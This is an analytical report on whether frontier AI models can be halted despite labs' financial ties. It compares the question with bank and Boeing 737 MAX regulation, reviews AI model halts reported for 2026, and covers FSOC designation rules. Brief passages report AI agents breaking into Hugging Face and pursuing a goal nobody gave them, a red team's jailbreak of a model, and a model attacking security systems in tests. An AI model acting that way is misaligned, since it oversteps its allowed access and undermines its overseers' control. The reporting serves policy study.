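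In December 2018 the FAA estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if the software was left unchanged, according to an analysis that a House committee published a year later. The FAA let the plane keep flying because it expected the pilot instructions to limit the danger until the new software was ready. On 10 March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

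China's regulator grounded the plane the next day, and Britain and the European Union followed on 12 March. Boeing's chief executive telephoned President Trump that day to defend the plane, and that evening the FAA said it had found no basis for grounding it. On 13 March Canada grounded the plane, citing satellite data that suggested the two flights had followed similar paths. The United States grounded it a few hours later.

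FAA officials said they had been waiting for evidence that linked the crashes. The House transportation committee's final report (2020) found that the FAA had delegated much of its safety work to Boeing's own employees, and that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their technical experts at Boeing's request. AI labs likewise run most of the tests on their own models.

The planes stayed grounded in the United States for about 20 months, until 18 November 2020. In January 2020 Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion, mainly in compensation to airlines and higher production costs. It stopped building the plane that month and did not restart until May. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin said that Boeing's problems could reduce US economic growth in 2020 by as much as half a percentage point.

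The losses spread to suppliers, as contagion models would predict. Spirit AeroSystems, which made the MAX's fuselage and earned more than half its revenue from the plane, announced 2,800 layoffs in January 2020. Boeing had kept buying parts for most of 2019, even though it could not deliver finished planes. In February 2020 it agreed to give Spirit another $225 million, partly as an advance on future deliveries.

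Public support came later, in response to the pandemic rather than the grounding. Congress set aside $17 billion in loans for companies important to national security, and many people expected Boeing to use them. Boeing instead raised $25 billion from bond investors, after the Federal Reserve promised to support the corporate bond market. Boeing survived the first year of the grounding without a bailout, but the pandemic makes it impossible to know whether it would have survived the second without one.

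### What separated leniency from enforcement

The episodes differ in several ways, so comparing them can't show how much each difference mattered. The table lists the two MAX crashes separately because the FAA responded to them so differently.

| Episode | What the public could see | Role of foreign authorities | Could officials stop the problem without closing the firm? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
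| US thrifts | Little, because accounting rules hid the losses | None | Rarely, once a thrift was deeply insolvent | Leniency for most of a decade |
| Japanese banks | Little, because banks disguised bad loans | Helped set the capital rules | Only with new capital, probably from the public | Leniency for about a decade |
| HSBC | Money laundering, after the event | Britain warned about the effects of prosecution | Yes | Fine and monitor, with no conviction |
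| Lehman Brothers | Investors losing confidence | Britain would not waive a rule for the buyer | No | Bankruptcy, then rescues of other firms |
| MAX after the first crash | 189 deaths, cause still under investigation | None grounded the fleet | Yes | Planes kept flying |
| MAX after the second crash | 346 deaths in two similar crashes | Grounded the plane first | Yes | 20-month grounding |

A failed AI evaluation usually resembles the hidden losses more than the crashes. The result is a test report about harm that has not yet happened, and the public may never read it. The FAA's estimate of 15 future crashes was the same kind of warning, and the agency did not ground the planes in response, even though one had already crashed. An official with a bad test result and no victims would probably find a halt harder to justify than the FAA did in March 2019. Publishing results promptly would help,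 because an official who ignored them could expect blame if the model later caused harm.

Foreign authorities seem to be tougher when their own public is in danger and the economic harm from a halt would fall on another country. When China and the European Union grounded Boeing's MAX, the workers whose jobs were at risk were in the United States. In the HSBC case, British officials argued for restraint toward a bank based in their own country. If this pattern holds, the European Commission should find it easier than the US government to withdraw an American model.

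But a European withdrawal would put less pressure on Washington than the foreign groundings did. The lab could keep selling the model in the United States, and Americans would see nothing like planes being turned away from foreign airports. The Commission also prefers to talk to a company before ordering anything, whereas the aviation regulators acted within days. China could add little pressure, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models there.

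An AI halt is more feasible because regulators can stop a product without closing its maker. Boeing still had other aircraft and a large defence business while the 737 MAX was grounded, and a lab can usually sell an older model. But airlines had few other places to buy a similar plane quickly, and the MAX was still valuable after 20 months. AI customers can switch much sooner, and if a benchmark lead fades as fast as PitchBook estimates, a 20-month halt would erase most of a model's commercial value. The lab would have to recover by selling its successor.

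Support for creditors made some regulatory actions easier and others harder. Boeing's payments helped its suppliers survive, which made the grounding easier to sustain. Deposit insurance made thrift closures harder because the government had promised to protect depositors without setting aside enough money. Each closure turned a hidden loss into an immediate public expense. A plan to halt a model and lend to its creditors could fail for the same reason if officials had to ask Congress for the money during a crisis.

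Without such a promise, halting a model costs the government little directly. This removes the motive for delay best supported by Brown and Dinç's study. Governments could create that motive by taking shares in labs, as OpenAI has proposed, or by guaranteeing labs' debts. Elections could still matter, since a halt that lowered share prices would be most awkward for politicians shortly before a vote.

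The number of firms in trouble may matter most. If only one lab's model failed a test, that lab would resemble a weak bank in a healthy system, where governments were more willing to act. If several labs' models had the same fault, the banking evidence suggests that officials would hesitate. The comparison isn't exact, because the weak banks Brown and Dinç studied were short of money, while labs whose models shared a dangerous fault might all be rich.

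The historical rules were also easier to apply than an AI danger threshold. Regulators could calculate a thrift's capital, though they chose to do so generously. Aviation authorities had decades of accident data. AI test results are often unclear, so an official who wants to avoid a halt can call a result inconclusive without changing any rule.

The FAA could ground every MAX in the country with one emergency order, but no US agency has an equivalent safety power over AI models. A halt is also harder to complete if a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it, because no regulator can recover every downloaded copy.

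## What happened when frontier models were held back in 2026

Labs and officials held back frontier models at least eight times in 2026, although no US agency can halt a model the way the FAA grounded the 737 MAX. This happened even though the companies involved already owned stakes in one another and owed one another large sums, which suggests that such ties don't make halts impossible.

The table counts a release to a few chosen customers as a deployment halt, because everyone else had to wait.

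| What stopped | Start and length | Who decided | Kind | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General release of Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April, no fixed end | Anthropic | Deployment halt (restricted release) | The model's hacking ability |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June, about 20 days; a few users regained Mythos 5 on 26 June | Commerce Department for foreigners, Anthropic for everyone else | Deployment halt (withdrawal) | Outside tests of the safeguards, which Anthropic disputed |
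| General release of GPT-5.6 Sol | 26 June, some weeks | OpenAI, at the administration's request | Deployment halt (restricted release) | Officials' security concerns, with no failed test |
| Training of OpenAI's latest models | Two weeks after a July security incident; the largest run waited until 28 August | OpenAI | Training pause | The incident, then early results from Astra |
| Some work on Astra, and its release | 7 August, some weeks | OpenAI | Training pause and deployment halt | A test result |
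| OpenAI's second pause | 20 September, 11 days | OpenAI | Pause that withdrew no product | Unclear |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | November to January, at least six weeks | Anthropic | Training pause | No test result or incident |
| General release of new Anthropic frontier models | Announced 30 November, no fixed end | Anthropic | Deployment halt | A finding that misuse filters were too weak |

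The June withdrawal, the Astra delay and Anthropic's suspension of general releases come closest to a halt after a failed evaluation. The training pauses are weaker evidence, because the labs kept selling their existing models.

### The June withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them, including citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*.

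Outside testers had already got past Fable 5's safeguards. Xander Davies leads the red team at Britain's AI safety institute, a group that attacks models to find their weaknesses. He wrote on 9 June that his colleagues needed only a few hours to build a jailbreak, a technique that makes a model ignore its restrictions. After two more days of work, they could sometimes get the model to take several steps of a malicious task.

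It is unclear whether this result influenced the order. The Wall Street Journal reported that the department was reacting to a warning from Amazon, whose researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information that could help with cyberattacks. According to the Journal, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about the findings.

Amazon's role is hard to reconcile with the claim that financial ties prevent halts. Amazon owned a large stake in Anthropic and expected Anthropic to pay it more than $100 billion for cloud capacity. That gave it reason to want the model to stay on sale, yet its chief executive reportedly raised the alarm. Amazon may have had its own reasons, since attackers could have used the model against its cloud customers. It also risked little income in the short run, because Anthropic still owed it the same money and could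 sell older models.

Anthropic said that the order resulted from a misunderstanding and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. According to O'Brien, Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that almost nobody in his industry believed the government had a factual basis for acting. The halt may therefore have been a mistake. Even so, officials took a leading lab's newest models offline on disputed evidence, so they are very likely capable of acting when the evidence is clear.

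David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, said the White House had first asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei had declined. Anthropic objected publicly. If Sacks was right, an order worked after a request had failed, though the two sides seem to have disagreed about the danger rather than about who would bear the cost.

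The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic applied only to foreigners. American customers lost access too, because of a practical problem with checking nationality. The case is therefore weaker evidence that officials would halt a model in the United States, although the earlier request that Sacks described would have done so.

The government eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer version for wider use, stayed offline. The government kept Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in total, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026). If that count starts on 12 June, the restrictions ended on about 1 July, the date traders on the prediction market Kalshi had been betting on.

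Hall expected officials to retreat under market pressure, which could explain why the halt lasted less than three weeks. Officials may instead have acted in haste and then found less danger than they feared during a security review. Share prices had not fallen when the models went offline, so there was little market pressure on officials. No supplier or lender is known to have asked for the models' return.

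Anthropic bore the direct loss, since it could sell neither model, but the loss barely shows in its revenue. Its published totals imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, even though both models were offline for most of the last three weeks of June. The models had been on sale for only three days before the order, so Anthropic lost sales it had hoped for but almost none of its existing income.

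### Releases limited to chosen customers

Anthropic had already held back a model voluntarily on 7 April, when it limited Mythos Preview to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies because it feared the model's hacking abilities. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that no AI company had launched a new model this way before, and that OpenAI was preparing a cybersecurity product for a similarly small set of partners.

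On 24 June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that US officials wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners and would approve access "customer by customer". The request came out of talks with the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology policy office. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) described it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

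OpenAI agreed, though it said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. It expected to release the model more broadly within weeks, and by 1 September Fortune was calling GPT-5.6 Sol the company's current frontier model. OpenAI gave up some weeks of sales to all but about 20 approved customers.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6's cyber capabilities "High", one level below the "Critical" threshold in its safety framework, and the model had not failed an evaluation. OpenAI relied heavily on outside funding, disagreed with the policy and considered the model safe enough to sell, but officials still got the company to restrict it.

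Representative Lori Trahan objected that political appointees were deciding who could use the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Her complaint about arbitrary power suggests a different worry from the one about financial ties. The administration found it easy to restrict a model but had no settled procedure for deciding when it should.

### OpenAI's pauses over Astra

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is the closest match to the halt under debate, because the company tested its own model, found a serious danger and delayed the release. The episode began in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored each kind of work once it judged that work safe.

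OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to sell. In this stage of training, a model tries out actions and receives rewards for good results. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). An incident, rather than an evaluation, prompted these training pauses. The company also permanently deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key role in the break-in.

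Astra had taken no part in the attack. But on 7 August OpenAI announced that, after several days of internal tests, it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to meet that threshold:

1. It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them without human help.
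2. It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and said it would strengthen its safeguards before any release. No one ordered it to do so, and a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily. OpenAI was following its own written framework, which required the delay but which no one outside the company could enforce.

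On 18 August, OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and that many Astra workloads remained paused. It estimated that monitoring its models used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored, but it did not put a dollar figure on the delay. Its suppliers probably lost little, because OpenAI would still owe them for any capacity it had committed to buy.

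OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, the model had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the user's computer. OpenAI nevertheless judged the safeguards now good enough for a release (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

OpenAI published some of the results behind that judgement. When testers used jailbreaks to request forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and tempted them with security systems they could attack instead. Without its usual safeguards, Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did.

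These figures show an improvement, but they don't show whether 25 days was long enough. Astra still complied with 8.5 percent of the forbidden requests, and OpenAI itself decided what rate was acceptable. Financial pressure could have influenced that decision without leaving any evidence. A company that needed the revenue might accept 8.5 percent where a richer one would wait for 2 percent, and both could truthfully say they had followed their framework.

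OpenAI's release plan is some evidence against that suspicion, because it restricted a feature the company especially wanted to sell. Most customers would get a version with limited hacking abilities, while a small group of testers, including the US government, would get the full version. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company regarded sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue and a priority for its new chief revenue officer. A spokesperson said the whole release had been delayed by "a certain number of weeks".

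OpenAI paused again on 20 September, for 11 days. It had restarted its largest run just over three weeks earlier, so the August pauses had not resolved the issue. But even if all of a lab's research computing stood idle for 11 days, the lab would waste only about 3 percent of its annual research computing bill.

### Anthropic's two decisions in November

On 12 September, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown that a group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet.

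Amodei proposed three steps. Labs would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei added that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had gone further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes two separate decisions, which some news reports treated as one.

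In the first case, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next frontier Claude model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic might extend it. Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company's current models remained available.

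The second decision was to halt deployment. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, because it found that its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei calling both steps "costly delays".

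The suspended releases matter more here than the training pause, which got most of the headlines. Anthropic kept finished models from the public because it found its safeguards inadequate, and it set no date for releasing them. It cited no government order or agreement with its competitors.

Anthropic was also unusually well placed to bear the cost. It had listed its shares on 19 November in the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). A company that has just raised that much can disappoint its suppliers and investors for a while, but a lab in the middle of a difficult funding round might choose differently.

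Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in an industry where leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Researchers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thought the delay would change little. In their model, it postponed the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though Lifland suspected this was slightly too low in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026).

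The estimate is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Researchers can improve training methods and run smaller experiments, then use what they have learned when the large run begins. Anthropic also plans to try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help develop the next one. Lifland expected this to have a larger effect if Anthropic kept it up, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The estimates cover only the delay in capabilities, not any benefit from better security in the meantime.

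Some readers doubted that Anthropic gave up anything by pausing. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one asked whether the company had just reached a natural gap between training runs. Another pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers to safety work. According to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, more than 100 employees were moving, including several senior leaders. Their time is expensive, and a lab that only wanted good publicity could have left them in their existing roles.

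Amodei considered a full pause in AI development neither feasible nor desirable, because he believed that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology has great benefits. He did not mention Anthropic's debts to its suppliers, but he wrote that the company had many times given up revenue or part of its lead to stay true to its mission.

### How share prices moved

Investors had their first chance to react to Amodei's September essay on Monday 14 September. Over the weekend Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had all supported him. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026) had predicted a limited effect. Huxiu's *AI巨头罕见联手呼吁放缓前沿AI发展，背后存在商业考量* (2026), a Chinese report on the calls, recorded these moves:

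| Company | Main connection to AI | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Investor in OpenAI | −10.7% at the close |
| Kioxia | Memory chips | −6.4% at the close |
| SK Hynix | Memory chips | −6.4% at the close |
| Samsung Electronics | Memory chips | −4.1% at the close |
| AMD | AI chips | −5.3% before the US market opened |
| Nvidia | AI chips | −2.1% before the US market opened |
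| Amazon | Cloud | −1.1% before the US market opened |
| Alphabet | Cloud and its own AI lab | −0.9% before the US market opened |
| Microsoft | Cloud | −0.6% before the US market opened |

*AI stocks fall after CEOs unite behind calls for slowdown* (Sunil, 2026) also linked that day's falls to Amodei's call. *Musk And Altman Back Amodei's AI Slowdown Call* (Scott, 2026) reported that chip stocks lost 5.9 percent in a single session.

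On 30 November, by contrast, Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 percent when the market opened after Amodei's second essay. Taken at face value, the two reactions suggest that investors feared an industry-wide slowdown in September but welcomed one company's restraint in November.

Economists use a method called an event study to check whether a piece of news really moved a share price. They first look at an earlier period, often several months, to see how the share normally moves with the whole market. They then work out how much it should have moved on the day of the news, and subtract that from what it did:

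ARᵢₜ = Rᵢₜ − (αᵢ + βᵢRₘₜ)

Here Rᵢₜ is the return on share i on day t, and Rₘₜ is the return on the market. αᵢ is the share's usual daily drift, and βᵢ measures how strongly the share follows the market. The remainder, ARᵢₜ, is the abnormal return, which counts as evidence only if it is large compared with the share's ordinary unexplained movements.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a chipmaker's share has no drift and normally moves 1.5 times as much as the market. On the day of the news, the market falls by 1 percent and the share by 5 percent. The share should have fallen by 1.5 percent, so its abnormal return is −3.5 percent. If its unexplained daily movements have a standard deviation of 2.5 percent, the abnormal return is 1.4 standard deviations below zero. Under a normal distribution, an unexplained movement at least that large in either direction happens on about one day in six.

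Chipmakers' shares tend to move together, so the number that fell in September adds little evidence, and ten falling chipmakers are closer to one observation than to ten. Altman had also just said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, partly for safety reasons. SoftBank has a large stake in OpenAI and would have to wait longer to sell at a public price, which could explain much of its unusually steep fall.

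Comparing companies' share-price falls is more useful, because market-wide news affects all of them. Chipmakers fell several times as far as the large cloud companies. Investors may have feared that labs would train less and order fewer chips, though chip shares also usually swing more widely. Nvidia had more money tied up in its customers than any other chipmaker, yet it fell less than AMD. If investors had mainly worried about losses spreading through cross-holdings and guarantees, Nvidia should have been among the worst hit.

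An event study is even less useful for explaining the rise on 30 November, because Anthropic's shares had traded on only six earlier days, too few to show how they normally move. Part of the rise may have been a recovery from a sell-off three sessions earlier, on 24 November. A share that falls from 100 to 90 and then gains 7 percent is still worth only 96.3. Rumours had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found new ways to break encryption. Some experts doubted them, but investors who believed them may have bought the shares. The 7 percent rise was also measured at the opening, and prices can change by the close.

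Even a genuine rise in share prices would not show that investors like halts. They may have concluded that a six-week delay would cost almost nothing, as Lifland's estimate suggests, or that it reduced the risk of an expensive accident. Share prices also respond only to surprises, and anyone who had read the September essay might have expected something similar.

Shares in three of Anthropic's partners rose after Fable 5 went offline in June. Investors seem to have reacted more to talk of slowing every lab than to the actual loss of one lab's best models. This is consistent with the network models of contagion, but two days with so much other news can't confirm them.

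A better test would cover many halts and compare suppliers by how much of their revenue came from the halted lab. The stock prices of the suppliers most dependent on the lab should fall furthest. There were too few halts in 2026 for this test, and labs often announced several decisions at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of a halt.

### What officials said in September

Sacks answered Amodei's first essay within a day. He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, and to stop asking for anything in return. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks wanted product liability to keep AI companies in check by making them pay for any harm they caused. He opposed requiring government approval before a model's release.

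David Sacks became more hostile in the following days. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said of the alarm about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." He also suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure had drawn attention to the risks. Hallas (2026) summarized his view in the headline *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

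Sacks objected on principle and because he suspected the labs' motives. He did not say that a slowdown would hurt share prices or lenders. His position leaves a lab free to halt its own model, but it is harder to reconcile with the events of June, when by his own account the White House asked Anthropic to patch or withdraw a product and the government then forced the company to act.

House Speaker Mike Johnson and Bessent talked about staying ahead of China. President Trump came closest to a financial argument when he warned that strong rules would bankrupt the labs, but he was talking about the labs, not about losses spreading to their suppliers and creditors. Nobody cited the fall in chip shares in these reported remarks.

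Officials may have been thinking of the markets without saying so. But on 14 September, when chip shares were visibly falling, a politician who wanted to defend the boom could easily have appealed to voters with retirement savings. Officials evidently thought rivalry with China and dislike of regulation were better arguments to make in public.

The labs' business partners also disagreed with one another. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told a conference on 15 September, "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Nvidia sells more chips when labs race. According to Parekh, the call to slow down was supported by Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, which owns part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Huxiu, however, listed him among those who warned that common safety standards could shut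 out smaller competitors.

Political incentives had shifted by the time Amodei published his second essay. Democrats had won the House in November's midterms after a campaign marked by the backlash against AI and data centres that Johnson described. Their leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had promised to make AI regulation a top priority. Hall had expected Democrats in power would also fear being blamed for a crash. They may still come to, but they campaigned as though restraining the industry would win more votes than it lost.

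### Halts that nobody has tried

Halting a frontier model is possible. Anthropic and OpenAI have some of the largest financial commitments in the industry, and both kept models from customers on safety grounds in 2026. The government forced one of these halts and requested another. In the public accounts, no lab, supplier or official cited financial ties as a reason to keep a model on sale.

These halts all cost little compared with the ones people worry about. Only the June order took away a product that customers were already using, and they had been using it for three days. In the other deployment halts, a lab postponed new income and kept selling its older models. No lab has withdrawn a main source of income and kept it off the market for several months. For Anthropic, that might mean removing every recent model from Claude Code, its programming tool.

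None of the halts is known to have caused a missed payment, the point at which serious trouble begins in models of contagion. Anthropic is now even further from that point. In October, it had enough cash to cover roughly 18 months of computing commitments with no revenue. The share sale would extend that to more than two years if all $81 billion went to the company, before salaries and other costs. Anthropic's restraint therefore shows little about what a lab would do if a halt threatened its survival.

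OpenAI is a somewhat harder test because it slowed down while it still needed investors' money. In early November it was well short of its funding target. The pauses may have made investors more cautious, and if so, that caution would be an early sign of the funding run that could hurt a lab long before it defaulted. But investors had many other reasons to hesitate, including OpenAI's heavy spending and the Hugging Face attack itself.

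Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 went to chosen partners from the start. Mythos 5 returned to a small group while Fable 5 was still offline, and OpenAI reserved Astra's full hacking abilities for selected testers. Anthropic's November suspension likewise covered only general release. There is a good security reason for selective access, since defenders need time to fix flaws before attackers can find them. But a lab would also choose it if it wanted to keep its most valuable customers during a halt. If a fault made a model dangerous in anyone's hands, the lab would have to cut off those customers too.

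## Whether rules for systemically important firms would make halts easier

No lab has yet had to go months without a main source of income. If a halt caused such a loss, officials would find it easier to keep the model off the market when the lab, its suppliers and their lenders had prepared for it. Since the 2008 financial crisis, US law has required large banks to prepare for financial trouble, and it lets officials extend similar requirements to some other financial companies.

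### How designation works

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a group of financial regulators that the Treasury secretary chairs. Under section 113, the council can designate a non-bank financial company for supervision by the Federal Reserve. Designated companies are usually called systemically important financial institutions, or SIFIs.

The council can use either of two grounds, which it restated in a proposal in the Federal Register (2026). One is that the company's financial distress could threaten the country's financial stability. The other is that its activities could do so, even if the company is healthy, because of their size, concentration or connections with other firms. The Act also requires the council to consider the company's debts, off-balance-sheet exposures and dealings with other large financial firms.

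The council can designate a firm only if at least two-thirds of its serving members agree, which means seven votes when all ten voting seats are filled. The Treasury secretary chairs the council and must vote in favor, so the secretary alone can block any designation. A company can ask for a hearing and then challenge the decision in court.

Section 165 requires the Fed to hold a designated company to stricter capital and liquidity requirements. The company must also take part in stress tests, limit how much it could lose if any one borrower or trading partner failed, and write a "living will", a plan for going through bankruptcy without harming the rest of the financial system.

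These standards could make a halt easier only indirectly, by helping firms survive the loss of income. They would give the Fed no power over which AI models a company releases.

### Why a lab or chipmaker probably can't be designated

The council can designate only companies that are "predominantly engaged" in financial activities, meaning that at least 85 percent of their revenue or assets comes from activities such as lending, insurance or investment. In April 2013, the Fed adopted a rule on how to apply this test (Insurance Journal, 2013).

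OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money by selling access to AI models, so they are very unlikely to pass the revenue test. Nvidia sells chips, but it also owned about $99 billion of stakes in its customers in July 2026. Even if all of those stakes counted as financial assets, they would make up at least 85 percent of Nvidia's total assets only if its other assets were worth less than about $17.5 billion, and the company earns more than five times that amount in a quarter.

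A financing subsidiary or leasing vehicle is a more plausible candidate for designation. In 2013, the council designated GE Capital but not its parent, the manufacturer General Electric. The vehicle that leases Google's chips to Anthropic, however, has only about $35 billion of debt. From 2012 to 2019, the council normally reviewed only companies with at least $50 billion of assets, and MetLife, the last company it designated, had hundreds of billions.

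The Act also lets the council place a non-financial company's financial activities under the Fed if the company has organized itself to evade the law. Evasion would be hard to prove against a chipmaker that guarantees a customer's data centre, because the chipmaker has an ordinary commercial reason for the guarantee.

### The MetLife case and the changing rules

The council has designated four companies under section 113: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and GE Capital. None is still on the list, according to a summary of the rules by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell.

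MetLife, which the council designated in December 2014, was the only firm to overturn its designation in court. Judge Rosemary Collyer annulled it in March 2016. She found that the council had broken its own guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to fall into financial distress. She also found that the council had assumed MetLife's failure would cause large losses without properly estimating them, and had refused to consider what designation would cost the company. The government appealed but dropped the case after President Trump took office.

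The council would have to produce the same kind of estimates if it tried to designate an AI company's financing arm. To show how losses would spread, it would need to know who owes what to whom, and much of that information is private.

Since the ruling, the council's guidance has changed with each administration. In 2019 the council decided to look first for risky activities across the financial system and to designate individual companies only if other regulators could not deal with the risk. It also promised to estimate how likely a company was to fall into distress and to compare the benefits of designating it with the costs. In 2023, under President Biden, it dropped these conditions.

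On 25 March 2026 the council proposed bringing most of them back. *Back to the Future* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, described the new path to designation as longer and narrower. A company would generally get 180 days to fix a problem before the council designated it, according to Lofchie's *FSOC Proposes Revised Framework for Nonbank Financial Company Designations*. The council would also have to find a threat of "severe damage on the broader U.S. economy", a higher bar than in 2023. The council had already gone more than a decade without designating a company before this proposal, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*.

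The fund industry's trade group, ICI, welcomed the proposal and urged the Senate to pass a related bill. Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC* (2026), written with Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund and the Sierra Club, opposed the proposal because it would make risky firms harder to designate.

The proposed guidance was still unfinished in July, when the council reviewed public comments and staff discussed what AI meant for capital markets, according to the U.S. Treasury (2026). *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) reproduces the official account of the next reported meeting, on 29 September. The council judged the financial system resilient and voted on the budget and the minutes, but the account records no vote on the guidance.

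The proposal would make AI firms especially hard to regulate this way because the council would treat obstacles to economic growth as possible risks to financial stability, and AI investment has supplied much of recent US growth. A Treasury secretary who wanted to protect the boom could therefore cite the council's guidance as a reason not to act.

Another part of the rules may suit AI better than designation. If the council found an activity risky, it could write to the responsible regulator and ask for a reply by a deadline. For example, it could ask bank regulators what they were doing about loans whose repayment depends on rent from a single lab. Because lenders already have supervisors, the council could raise the issue with them without having to show that a lab is a financial company. But the council could not force the regulator to act.

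### Does designation prepare a firm or promise it a rescue?

Supporters of designation expect it to make firms safer. The best example is GE Capital, which sold more than half its assets after its designation and relied much less on short-term borrowing. The council released it in June 2016. General Electric had commercial reasons to shrink the business, but it also said it wanted to end the designation.

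Living wills have had some effect too. In April 2016 the Fed and the FDIC, which insures deposits, rejected the plans of five large US banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. Wells Fargo's revised plan also failed, so in December the regulators restricted its expansion until it fixed the problems. The rules covered these banks because of their size, without a vote by the council, but the episode shows that regulators can make powerful firms prepare for failure.

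The evidence on capital is more limited. The Fed never finished its special capital rules for designated insurers, so AIG, Prudential and MetLife left the list without having to meet them.

Critics worry that investors read designation as systemically important as a promise of rescue, which would encourage moral hazard. In September 1984 a US bank regulator told Congress that the largest banks were too big to fail, and the Wall Street Journal named eleven banks that it thought he meant. *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects* (O'Hara and Shaw, 1990) found that shares in these banks rose in response, while shares in other banks fell.

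The 1984 statement offered protection without stricter rules. Designation brings both, so its overall effect is less obvious. Moenninghoff, Ongena and Wieandt (2015), in *The Perennial Challenge to Counter Too-Big-to-Fail in Banking*, studied share prices around announcements of international rules for the most important global banks. The new rules reduced the banks' value, and the official naming of the banks offset only part of this loss, so the burden of the rules outweighed the benefit of being named.

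MetLife's lawsuit against its designation as systemically important supports the same conclusion. The company would have had little reason to sue if it had expected to gain from an implied guarantee, and its shares rose by about 5 percent on the day it won.

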